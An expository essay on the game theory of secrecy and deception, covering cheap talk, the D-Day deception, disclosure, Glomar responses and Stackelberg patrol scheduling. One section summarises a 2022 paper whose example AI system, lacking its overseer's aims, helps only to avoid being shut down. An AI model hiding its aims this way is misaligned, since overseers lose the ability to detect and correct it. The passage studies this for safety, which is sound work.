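Suppose the same card in the card-guessing game stays face down for round after round, with no fixed end. Only the first player has seen it, and neither player sees any winnings. He could name red in odd rounds and black in even ones, whatever the card is, while the second player always names the other colour. She then learns nothing about the card from his guesses, and each player averages $3 per round. He has a good reason to keep to this pattern, because if he ever breaks it, she can copy all his later guesses, which limits him to $2 per round.

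Repetition removes the disadvantage of being known to be informed, because he can show that he isn't using what he knows. But there is also an equilibrium in which he names the true colour every time, she copies him, and each gets $2. The game therefore has no single value for a formula like cav u to give.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns described a more general agreement, which they called a joint plan. The informed player draws a message from a lottery that depends on the secret and encodes it in her first few moves. Both players then follow a pattern of actions determined by the message, and each punishes the other for deviating. Sorin proved in 1983 that an equilibrium of this kind always exists when there are two possible secrets, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk proved it for any finite number in 1995.

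Some equilibria require the informed player to reveal information in several stages. Hart showed in 1985 that the players may have to alternate between messages about the secret and random choices among ways to continue. If they disagree about which continuation is better, neither can be trusted to make the random choice alone. Instead, each can choose heads or tails at random, and they follow one plan if their choices match and the other if they differ. As long as one player chooses heads and tails with equal probability, the other can't change the odds.

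Column's beliefs still average to the prior if he knows Row's strategy, and Row can still use a lottery to reveal part of what she knows. As in the zero-sum case, she eventually has almost nothing left to reveal, and play settles into a pattern that hardly depends on the secret. But a joint plan works only if she is willing to follow its lottery. Whatever the secret is, every message the plan might have her send must give her the same payoff, and no other message can give her more. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* finds a similar condition for players who discount the future only slightly: neither type of informed player can gain by mimicking the other. In the card game, a player who could win more by pretending to have seen the other colour would do so, and the second player would misread his guesses.

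## The D-Day deception: silence, talk and lies between enemies

A joint plan works only if the informed player has no reason to send the wrong message. Enemies in war almost always have such a reason, yet they send each other messages and sometimes believe them. A famous example is the Allied deception about the invasion of France in June 1944.

### What the Allies did

The Allies could land at the Pas de Calais or in Normandy. HistoryNet explains that Calais was the obvious choice because the Channel is narrowest there, so ships would have the shortest crossing and British-based fighters could spend more time over the invasion area. The Germans therefore built their strongest fixed defences at Calais and placed most of their panzer divisions in France behind them, but Eisenhower, the Allied commander, chose Normandy.

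The Allies wanted the Germans to keep strengthening Calais. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes how the Allies did this in Operation Fortitude. They invented an army group under General Patton, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. They sent coded radio messages for the Germans to intercept and fed false information to known enemy agents. Even after the invasion began, they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German high command took the Normandy landings for a diversion, and 19 divisions stayed at Calais.

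Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, finds two things puzzling about this story, though he admits the real history was much more complex. First, the Germans trusted evidence that an enemy could easily fake. Second, if the Allies expected the trick to work, they could have pretended to be heading for Normandy and then attacked an undefended Calais, which would have been worth more to them.

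### An adviser with slightly different aims

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and can't be verified. Crawford and Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Crawford illustrates it with Henry Chichele, Archbishop of Canterbury, advising King Henry VI in 1436 on how generously to endow an Oxford college. Only Chichele knows the right amount. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The king wants to give the right amount, but Chichele, who has nephews who need jobs, wants him to give b more. Each man's loss is the square of the distance between the endowment and his ideal.

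Let b be 0.05. If the king believed exact figures, Chichele would add 0.05 to the true figure. If the king expected this and subtracted 0.05, Chichele would add 0.10, and so on. The king can therefore rely only on vaguer figures. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the adviser divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

When the king hears an interval, his best guess is its midpoint, so he gives that amount. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, Chichele must find both reports equally good. His ideal, which is b above the boundary, must then be halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length w and the upper one has length v, their midpoints are w/2 below the boundary and v/2 above it. The halfway point is (v − w)/4 above the boundary, and setting this equal to b gives

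v = w + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer when b is 1/20. If the lowest interval has length w, three intervals fill the scale when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, which gives w = 0.133 and puts the boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals don't fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Chichele can therefore send at most three useful messages, and the king responds by giving 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733.

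Even two intervals fit only if their widths, w and w + 4b, add up to 1 for some w above zero, which requires b to be less than 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the king learns nothing and always gives 0.5. For any b, there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing and the king ignores them.

Chichele's ability to lie hurts both men. With three messages, the king's average loss is 0.016 and Chichele's is 0.018. If the king knew the truth, their losses would be 0 and 0.0025. Sobel notes in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) that in a broad class of such models both players would on average prefer the listener to be fully informed. He also shows that the vagueness needn't involve lies, since Chichele can truthfully say that the right amount is between 0.133 and 0.467. The king would learn just as much if the two men used a code in which every message was literally false.

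### Cheap talk in a zero-sum game

The king learns something only because he and Chichele want nearly the same thing. Suppose instead that two enemies play a zero-sum game, and one of them can first send a message. Whatever she says, each side's maximin strategy still guarantees the same payoff, so cheap talk can't change either side's equilibrium payoff. Crawford explains the same result from the sender's side. If her message helped her opponent, she would lose as much as he gained, so she would do better to send an uninformative one.

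If faking Patton's army cost the Allies nothing, a rational German command facing rational Allies should have ignored the evidence for it. Economists have tried to explain why the deception worked by supposing that the evidence was costly to fake, or that some commanders are less than fully rational.

### Feints that cost something

In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker divides one unit of force between two places. In the simplest version, only one place matters, and only she knows which. The defender gets a signal of where she has sent more force, then divides a unit of his own. Her payoff is her force at the place that matters minus his force there.

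The defender can't ignore this signal. If he did, the attacker would send her whole force to the real target. The signal would then always be accurate, and he would do better to use it.

How much the attacker feints depends on how well the defender can see her forces. If his signal is noisy, she always sends a small force to the wrong place and the rest to the real target. If his signal is reliable, a small feint has little effect on what he sees, so she sometimes sends everything to the real target and sometimes sends more than half her force to the wrong place.

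In the extreme case, the defender can always tell where the larger force is. He puts 3/4 of his force there and 1/4 at the other place. If the attacker sends everything to the real target, she has 1 against his 3/4. If she feints, she keeps just under 1/2 at the real target, where he has 1/4. Her advantage is about 1/4 either way, so she is willing to randomise between the two.

The attacker can gain when the defender sees better. If the slightest feint turns the signal into a coin toss, her advantage is close to 1/2. If the chance that the signal points to a place equals the share of her force there, she has no advantage. If the defender always knows which force is larger, her advantage rises to 1/4, because a bare majority of her force is enough to produce a false signal.

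Hendricks and McAfee give Normandy as an example of a noisy signal. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; journal version 2003), Crawford doubts that their model fits. He thinks the fakery in Fortitude took so few resources that it was closer to cheap talk than to moving a large part of an army. In the model, the Allies also choose at random whether to feint at Calais or at Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee report that an earlier version allowed the two places to differ in value, with similar results, but the attacker still chose between them at random. Crawford also finds it hard to believe that both sides in a one-off conflict would know such a delicate mixed-strategy equilibrium.

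### A population with some naive players

Crawford gives the Allies the payoffs below, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. The number a is greater than 1, because a surprise attack is easier at Calais.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a is 1.4, Crawford's illustrative value. In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), or about 42%, and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies' average payoff is a/(1 + a), or about 0.58. They land in Normandy while the Germans defend Calais about a third of the time (0.58 × 0.58), so this outcome in 1944 doesn't by itself show that anyone was fooled.

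Now suppose the Allies first announce a target, and the announcement itself doesn't affect either side's payoffs. Crawford assumes that each side's commander is drawn at random from a population that includes some naive people. Naive Germans are either believers, who defend the place the Allies announce, or inverters, who defend the other one. Naive Allies all attack Calais, but truth-tellers announce Calais while liars announce Normandy. The remaining commanders are fully rational and know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing.

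Suppose 45% of German commanders are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are rational. Suppose also that 60% of the Allies are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are rational. Crawford's conditions then give an equilibrium in which the rational Allies announce Calais and attack Normandy, as the real Allies did.

The rational Germans defend Calais whatever they hear. Only liars announce Normandy, and they attack Calais. An announcement of Calais is equally likely to come from a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or from a rational commander, who will attack Normandy. The Germans can't do well against both, so they guard against the truth-teller, who could inflict a loss of 1.4, compared with 1 from the rational commander.

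The rational Allies choose the message that fools believers, since believers outnumber inverters. If they announce Normandy and attack Calais, they surprise only the believers and gain 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. If they announce Calais and attack Normandy, they surprise both the believers and the rational Germans, and gain 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. This would explain why the Allies settled for the less valuable target.

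| Allied commander | Average gain | German commander | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.85 | Rational | 0.20 |
| Liar | 0.63 | Inverter | 0.28 |
| Truth-teller | 0.21 | Believer | 1.04 |

Rational commanders on both sides do better than the 0.58 they would expect if there were no naive players. Although the rational Germans still lose to the rational Allies, the Germans have no false beliefs. They know that half the commanders who announce Calais will land in Normandy.

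If believers are common enough, the rational Allies instead announce Normandy and attack Calais. With three believers for every inverter, they do this when more than 58% of Germans are believers.

When most commanders on both sides are rational, this kind of exploitation can't last. If nearly everyone who announced Calais was going to land in Normandy, the rational Germans would defend Normandy. In equilibrium, the rational Allies randomise both what they announce and where they attack. They choose their odds so that, whichever place is announced, 42% of all the Allied commanders who announce it, including the naive ones, attack Calais. Similarly, 42% of all the Germans who hear either announcement defend Normandy. Believers, inverters and rational Germans then all lose 0.58 on average, the same as they would without any announcements, so the rational players' mixing unintentionally protects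 the naive ones.

Crawford suggests that rational players will become more common as long as they do better than naive ones, which would move the population towards this second kind of equilibrium. Naive players can survive there because they no longer do worse than anyone else.

The model explains both of Crawford's puzzles only if there are enough naive commanders of the right kinds, and he does not measure how many there were in 1944. It also covers only one decision, whereas the Germans kept divisions at Calais even after the Allies had landed in Normandy, when they had to judge whether a second landing would follow.

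### How people lie in an experiment

Crawford's theory assumes that people begin with a message's literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then consider the sender's motives. He calls the evidence for this limited. The main experiment he discusses, by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), involved lies about a fact, so it is only indirect evidence of how people interpret lies about intentions.

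In that experiment, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a number from the same range. The receiver then chose a number and did best by matching the true one. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number higher than the true one by b, which was 0, 1 or 2.

When b was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When b is 1, messages in even the most informative equilibrium reveal only whether the true number is 1. When b is 2, equilibrium messages reveal nothing, and the receiver should always choose 3. In both cases, senders exaggerated, but their messages revealed more about the true number than the theory allows. Receivers trusted the messages more than they should have and chose numbers that were too high. As the theory predicts, less information got through as b increased.

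Many subjects seemed to start from honesty and reason one, two or three steps ahead. A sender who expects to be believed adds b to the truth. A receiver who expects this subtracts b, and a sender who expects the receiver to do so adds 2b. All of them start from the literal meaning, so the messages still carry some truth and receivers still partly trust them. This supports Crawford's account of naive players, but the senders were advisers whose interests partly matched the receivers', not enemies in a war.

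### When silence gives the answer away

An agent who doesn't want to lie can say nothing. Whether this keeps a secret depends partly on whether the agent could have proved the facts. Grossman and Milgrom analysed this problem in 1981. According to Sobel, the sender in their models can withhold information but can't make false claims.

Suppose a job applicant has taken an exam, all scores from 0 to 50 are equally likely, and she can show her certificate at no cost. If no one showed a certificate, an employer would assume the average score of 25. Everyone who scored above 25 would then do better to show theirs. The silent applicants would now average 12.5, so those with 13 or more would show theirs too. The average of the rest would fall to 6, then 3, then 1.5. In the end, the employer assumes anyone who stays silent scored 0. Economists call this unravelling.

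It stops early if the employer isn't sure the applicant has proof. Suppose half of all applicants have lost their certificates. If the rest show theirs only when they scored 21 or more, the silent applicants average about 20.6. Someone who scored 15 now does better to hide her certificate, because the employer may think she has lost it.

Unravelling also requires that everyone wants to push the listener's beliefs in the same direction. Every applicant wants the employer to think her score is high, so the employer can take silence as a sign of a low one. On D-Day, an army bound for Normandy wanted the Germans to expect it at Calais, but an army bound for Calais would have wanted them to expect it in Normandy. Neither would have offered proof of its target, so the Germans could infer nothing from the lack of proof. Hendricks and McAfee credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with the term "inverted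 signalling" for cases where each type wants to pass for the other.

### Refusing to answer every time

A direct question can make silence revealing even when nobody can prove anything. Suppose an official always says no when the truthful answer is no, and otherwise refuses to comment. Anyone who knows this can treat a refusal as a yes. Refusing protects a secret only if the official also refuses when the truthful answer is no.

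In 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the US Central Intelligence Agency for records of its reported efforts to stop newspapers writing about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records. Americans still call this kind of answer a Glomar response.

The protection depends on how consistently the agency refuses to answer. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions, and the true answer to 50 of them is yes, which it must keep secret.

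| Harmless questions it refuses to answer | Chance that a refusal hides a yes |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 34% |
| Half | 9.5% |
| All | 5% |

Refusing half the harmless questions therefore provides most of the protection. But the average probability of a yes is 5% under every policy, so any suspicion the agency removes from the 50 secret cases falls on harmless ones. The public also goes without 475 harmless answers if the agency refuses half of those questions, or 950 if it refuses them all. And the agency has to start refusing before it has a secret to protect, then keep refusing even when answering no would be easier, just as the attacker has to send some ships into a storm to protect the ones he sends in calm weather.

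The policy is even harder for individuals. In his 2018 essay *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky discusses how many innocent questions a person would have to refuse because she might have had something to hide in slightly different circumstances. He proposes a less demanding rule, that she should not lie where an unusually honest person wouldn't, and should always answer truthfully when asked in what circumstances she would lie. Others must not use these questions to extract the secret itself. Like a poker player who publishes his strategy but hides his cards, she lets others know when she might lie but not whether she is lying now.

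The rule still permits some lies, so people have to trust what she says about her own policy. Consistently refusing to answer requires less trust, because once the facts come out, anyone can check whether she also refused harmless questions.

### Withholding, deceiving and lying

Sobel distinguishes lying, which depends on what the words mean, from deception, which depends on what the listener believes. A statement is a lie if its accepted meaning rules out what the speaker believes to be true, regardless of the speaker's intent or the listener's reaction. A true statement can be less than the whole truth.

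A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the listener with more accurate beliefs. More exactly, the beliefs the deceptive message produces must be a mixture of the beliefs the other message would have produced and beliefs that rule out the truth. Suppose the Allies are going to Normandy, and the Germans would give Normandy a probability of 50% after one message and 25% after another. The second belief is an equal mixture of the first and certainty that the Allies are going to Calais, so the second message is deceptive.

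Sobel compares a message with the sender's other options, not with what the listener believed beforehand. Silence can therefore be deceptive on his definition even if it leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged. Under the narrower definition that fitted a poker bluff, an act is deceptive only if it makes beliefs less accurate than they were.

| What the sender does | Lie? | Deceptive by Sobel's definition? | Are beliefs less accurate than before? |
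|---|---|---|---|
| The Allies say nothing, although the Germans would have believed the truth | No | Yes | No |
| A referee overpraises a candidate, and readers discount it correctly | Yes | No | No |
| A general lights fires where he really is, and his enemy assumes a trick | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent reports a false landing site, and the Germans believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Crawford takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road, where he is waiting in ambush. The fires are a true message, but the fleeing Cao Cao expects a lie. He thinks they are meant to scare him away from an empty road, so he goes that way and Kongming catches him.

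Under Sobel's definition, a listener who ignores every message can't be deceived. So if the Germans wouldn't have believed the Allies whatever they said, the Allies' silence about Normandy wasn't deceptive.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, propose a definition that doesn't mention beliefs, because it is debatable whether artificial agents have them. They consider an equilibrium and compare it with a version of the game in which the target can observe the fact in question. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive the target about that fact if two conditions hold:

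- The agent has an incentive to influence the target's choice, but would have none if the target could observe the fact.
- The target chooses differently from how it would if it could observe the fact.

Their main example is an AI system that is equally likely to share a human's aims or not. Only the system knows which. It decides whether to help, then the human decides whether to shut it down. A system that doesn't share the human's aims gets −1 for helping and 1 for not helping, plus 10 if it stays on or −10 if the human shuts it down. If it helped only when it shared the human's aims, the human would shut it down whenever it didn't help, so it always helps and the human never shuts it down. If the human could see its aims, she would shut it down half the time, so both conditions hold.

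This definition covers lies, omissions and even blocking access to information the agent itself doesn't have. Ward and colleagues suggest such a high standard suits safety-critical applications. But it doesn't distinguish withholding information from misleading someone. In their example, the human's belief stays at 50%.

### Can an agent keep secrets without misleading anyone?

The best argument that an agent must sometimes mislead is that silence isn't always possible. An army has to assemble somewhere, and the enemy may see it. Suppose a defender can always tell which of an attacker's two forces is larger. If the attacker always sends everything to her real target, the defender matches her and she gains nothing. If she always splits her force equally to hide her plan, he learns nothing, but she still gains nothing on average because half her force is in the wrong place. She gains 1/4 if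 she sometimes feints.

Lying can also help. In the example with naive commanders, the rational Allies gained 0.85 by lying. If they had truthfully announced Normandy and attacked it, the inverters and the rational Germans would still have defended Calais, and the Allies would have gained only 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55.

The best reply is that the attacker can gain from feinting without giving the defender false beliefs. If the defender is risk-neutral, the attacker feints half the time in equilibrium. The larger force is then equally likely to be at the real target or the wrong one, so seeing it doesn't change the defender's belief. She could announce these odds in advance, and by Sobel's definition she deceives nobody. The reply is weaker if the defender is risk-averse. The attacker then feints less than half the time, so the larger force is some evidence of her real target, and each feint makes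 his belief less accurate.

Lying is even less necessary against an enemy, because an agent that can hide its choice can secure the value of the game without it. The Allies could have said nothing, chosen a target with the equilibrium odds and averaged 0.58 against any German strategy. Any further gain from lying comes from the enemy's mistakes. The exception is someone who faces a direct question and hasn't made a habit of refusing such questions, as she should have years ago. Refusing now may give the answer away.

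## Airport patrols: publishing the odds and hiding the schedule

The Allies had to hide a single landing, but airport police patrol every day, so an attacker who watches long enough can learn how often they guard each terminal. The police can choose odds that still protect the airport once the attacker knows them, as long as he can't find out where the officers will be on a given day.

### One guard and two terminals

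Suppose one guard protects two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and he gets nothing if he meets the guard. She wants him to get as little as possible, so the game is zero-sum. If she guards the large terminal with probability c, attacking it is worth 3(1 − c) to him and attacking the small one is worth c. The two values are equal when c is 3/4, and he then expects 3/4 wherever he attacks. By the minimax theorem, she can't reduce this further, and knowing the odds doesn't help him.

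If he also learns each day's draw, he attacks whichever terminal she has left empty. He gets 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. Once she knows about the leak, she should stop randomising and stay at the large terminal, which limits him to 1.

With more targets, the best plan may leave some unguarded. Suppose there is also a medium terminal, worth 2 to the attacker. The guard should spend 60% of her days at the large terminal and 40% at the medium one, so that he expects 1.2 from attacking either. She never visits the small terminal and can safely say so, because he would get only 1 there.

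### When it pays to commit first

In a zero-sum game, the best odds are merely safe to publish. In other games, publishing them can be better than keeping them secret. Game theorists study this with the model that Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced in 1934, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing. Conitzer and Sandholm gave this example in 2006, with Row's payoff first:

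| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Row: Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is better for Row whatever Column does. If they move at the same time, Column expects Top and plays Left, and Row gets 2. If Row can commit to Bottom first, Column plays Right and Row gets 3.

She does even better by committing to play each row half the time. Left and Right are then both worth 1/2 to Column, and if he plays Right, she averages (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, but she doesn't need that assumption. If she plays Bottom 51% of the time, Right is strictly better for him and she still averages 3.49.

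This works only if Column sees her odds but not her draw. If he saw the draw as well, he would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and she would average 2.5. If he saw neither, she would get 2 again.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. For Nash equilibrium, this is because she could always commit to her equilibrium strategy. Committing to a single action can be much worse. In matching pennies, for example, a player who has to show her coin first always loses.

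Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a commitment must be irreversible and that the other side must reliably learn of it. Row would like to break her commitment, because once Column has chosen Right, Top gives her a payoff of 4. Police who patrol every day are more credible, since an attacker can compare their record with the odds they claim to use.

### Patrols that work whether or not anyone is watching

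Some attackers strike without watching first, especially if the officers are undercover. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues asked which odds a defender should use if she doesn't know whether the attacker can see them. In their model, she divides her resources among several targets and he attacks one. Guarding a target always helps her and hurts him, but the game needn't be zero-sum, because he may, for instance, care about publicity or the cost of the attack.

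Suppose the police lose 2 if an attack on the large terminal succeeds and 10 if an attack on the small one does, while the attacker still values these successes at 3 and 1. If he can't see the odds, the police must still guard the large terminal with probability 3/4 in equilibrium, because only those odds make him indifferent between the two targets. He attacks the large terminal with probability 5/6, which makes the police indifferent about which terminal to guard, and they lose about 1.67 on average.

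If the attacker can see the odds, the police should use the same ones, or guard the large terminal very slightly less. He then attacks the large terminal, and they lose only 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Being watched helps the police because they can steer him to the terminal where he does less harm.

Steering the attacker this way is risky if the defenders misjudge what he wants. If he valued the small terminal at 1.1 instead of 1, he would attack it, and their expected loss would be 7.5. They can protect against this by guarding the large terminal only 70% of the time, which raises their expected loss from 0.5 to 0.6.

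Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind with a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's maximum payoff. Her Nash strategies therefore depend on his payoffs and not on her own, as in matching pennies with unequal prizes. If she has several such strategies, she can safely use any of them, because each forms an equilibrium with every one of his equilibrium strategies.

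The defender's best commitment is also one of these strategies if every team that can protect a group of targets can also protect just some of them. To see why, suppose a commitment gave the attacker more than the minimum. She could then add protection to all the targets that tempt him most, keeping them equally tempting, and an attack on any of them would hurt her less. Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each team there covers one place at a time.

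Air marshals don't meet this condition, because they have to fly complete tours. In an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, one marshal can fly either a tour of flights 1 and 2 or a tour of flights 3 and 4.

| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff, marshal on board | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff, no marshal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defender's payoff, marshal on board | 10 | −2 | 1 |
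| Defender's payoff, no marshal | 9 | −3 | 0 |

The attacker never wants to attack flight 3 or 4. If he can't see the odds, the defender has no reason to protect those flights, so the marshal always flies the first tour. The attacker then chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

If the attacker can see the odds, the defender should send the marshal on the apparently useless second tour half the time. Attacking either flight 1 or flight 2 is then worth 3.5 to the attacker. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he attacks flight 1 and she gets 9.5. The marshal could instead stay on the first tour, guard only flight 2 and travel on flight 1 as an ordinary passenger. This would work only if the attacker believed that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking of flight 1, and it is hard to convince him of that.

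In the researchers' computer experiments, such exceptions were extremely rare when the attacker could strike only one target, but much more common when he could strike several. In one of their examples, the attacker can hit two of three targets. If he attacks the sensitive target, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if she guards it. If he attacks either of the other two, she loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if she guards it.

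If the attacker can't see the defender's odds, guarding the sensitive target saves her too little to be worthwhile. He attacks it along with one of the others, and she loses 12.5 on average. If he can see the odds, she guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time. He is then willing to attack the other two instead, and her average loss is 5. Guards at the sensitive target help her mainly by deterring him, so he has to know about them.

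Attackers may also see some precautions and miss others, for example if some officers wear uniforms and some don't. Conitzer (2016) studies this intermediate case in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*.

### When the follower may misread the commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower has even a slight chance of misperceiving her choice. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim in a game with the same structure as Conitzer and Sandholm's. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

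| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 3.20, 4.80 | 6.40, 3.20 |
| Leader: Bottom | 1.60, 0.80 | 4.80, 2.40 |

The leader should play Bottom if the follower sees her choice perfectly. He then plays Right, and she gets 4.80 instead of the 3.20 she would get if they moved at the same time.

Now suppose he gets a report of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If he expects her to always play Bottom, he should dismiss any report of Top as an error and play Right. But then she could play Top and get 6.40, so he can't reasonably expect her to always play Bottom. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, she plays Top and he plays Left whatever the report.

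Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. The game has another equilibrium, in which the leader plays Bottom 99% of the time. In 10,000 games, the follower would get 99 false reports of Top and 99 true ones. A report of Top is therefore equally likely to be true or false, which leaves him indifferent between his actions. If he plays Right after 49% of the reports of Top and after every report of Bottom, she is indifferent between her actions too. She averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect reports. If the reports are wrong 10% of the time, she still averages 4.60 in the corresponding equilibrium.

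In the experiment, 120 economics students played five rounds, each time with a different partner. There were three groups of 20 leaders, and the accuracy of the reports differed between groups. The table shows how many leaders chose Bottom.

| Errors in the reports | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

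In an extra session with 10% errors and ten rounds, the number rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the reports, playing Left in only 16 of 212 cases after a report of Bottom, and leaders learned to take advantage of this trust. Huck and Müller suspect that the group with perfect reports got bored, because some leaders gave up a good strategy for no obvious reason.

These results count strongly against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. They support van Damme and Hurkens less firmly, because followers received too few reports of Top to test well how they respond to one.

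In games with more than one leader or follower, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for nearly all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small observation errors. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, the leader's advantage can also disappear if the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader's move. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the advantage when the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

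Attackers' errors in observing patrols are less of a threat to the airport police than to air marshals. An attacker who misreads one day's airport patrol can watch for another month. If he sees nothing at all, the police lose only the benefit of influencing his choice, and their odds are still the right ones. For air marshals, flying the second tour makes sense only if attackers notice it.

### Schedules at airports and ports

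Police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR in 2007. It sets the times and places of checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and assigns dog teams to terminals. A similar program, IRIS, assigns US air marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues also mention GUARDS, which the Transportation Security Administration was testing for possible use at over 400 airports.

ARMOR starts with estimates of how much an attack on each target would matter to the police and to several possible types of attacker. It calculates the best mixed strategy to commit to, then draws a schedule from it. The calculation gets much harder as the number of possible schedules and attacker types grows. Korzhyk and colleagues thought the exact methods for several attacker types were practical only for small security games.

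The US Coast Guard began using another program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011. Shieh and colleagues, who described it in 2012, assumed that attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes make mistakes. This assumption reduces the danger of relying on a precise prediction, as the police did when they guarded the large terminal exactly three-quarters of the time.

The researchers compared PROTECT's patrols with ones that people had planned by hand. They also reported that a team playing attackers judged the port's patrols a better deterrent after the switch to PROTECT. This is useful evidence that the new schedules were harder to predict, but only weak evidence that they prevented attacks, since the team was estimating how real attackers would react.

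Real attacks are too rare to settle the question. Suppose an airport would normally suffer one attack every 50 years, and better patrols cut this to one every 100. The chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Simulations can't settle it either if they score schedules with the same payoffs the program used to choose them.

An attacker already at the airport may also see today's checkpoint before he decides where to go. Against him, the police are like the guard whose draw has leaked, and choosing the odds well doesn't help them much.

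### When a defender should hide more

In these models, the defender has little reason to hide her odds. But Zhuang and Bier, in work published around 2010, found that she can gain from secrecy or deception if she has private information, for example about how well her defences work.

Suppose half of a country's ports have a hidden detector. An attack is worth 1 to the attacker at a port without a detector and −2 at a port with one. If every port's operator disclosed whether it had a detector, he would attack the ports without them. If no operator discloses this, he expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2 from any attack, so he attacks none of them. Operators with detectors gain nothing by disclosing them, because secrecy already protects their ports.

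Keeping quiet about which ports have detectors deters the attacker only if more than a third of ports have them. If only a quarter had them, attacking a silent port would be worth 1/4 to him. Ports with detectors would then want to prove it, and he could safely attack the rest. This is the same unravelling that forced job applicants to show their exam results.

A port could also install a fake detector. If the attacker can see the detectors but can't tell real ones from fakes, they deter him as long as more than a third are real. So it doesn't harm the ports if he knows the proportion, provided each port hides whether its own detector is real.

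### Attackers who fake their preferences

To choose the best odds, a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to know what she wants, since he can respond to her patrols. She can try to learn his preferences from his past attacks, but in 2019 Gan and colleagues showed that he can manipulate her by acting as if he wanted something else. They found that this normally leads her to her maximin strategy, which she could have worked out without learning anything about him.

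In the two-terminal example, the attacker values the large terminal at 3 and the small one at 1. The police lose 2 if an attack on the large terminal succeeds and 10 if an attack on the small one does. Suppose the attacker chooses the small terminal whenever the police guard it less than 5/6 of the time, and otherwise chooses the large one. Someone who valued the small terminal five times as much as the large one would behave the same way.

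If the police believe this, their best commitment is to guard the small terminal 5/6 of the time. The attacker then attacks the large terminal and gets 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 on average, instead of the 0.75 he would get if the police knew the truth. The police's average loss rises from 0.5 to 1.67.

The pretence lowers the attacker's average payoff while the defenders are still learning. If they guard each terminal half the time, for example, he has to attack the small one and average 0.5, when he could average 1.5 at the large one. As with the fake bias in matching pennies, this makes sense only if he expects to attack often enough afterwards to make up the loss. Few terrorists expect that, but poachers and smugglers may.

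The police can also limit the damage by guarding the small terminal 5/6 of the time, which holds their average loss to 1.67 whatever the attacker wants. By pretending, he can therefore only take away what they hoped to gain by learning about him. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to how she will use what she learns, and that she account for the attacker's incentive to pretend when choosing this policy. Birmpas and colleagues (2020) showed that the follower can efficiently calculate nearly the best preferences to fake in Stackelberg games more generally.

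### Security by obscurity

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. The users still have to hide the key, the particular setting they use for their messages. Similarly, police can reveal how they choose their patrols as long as they hide today's schedule.

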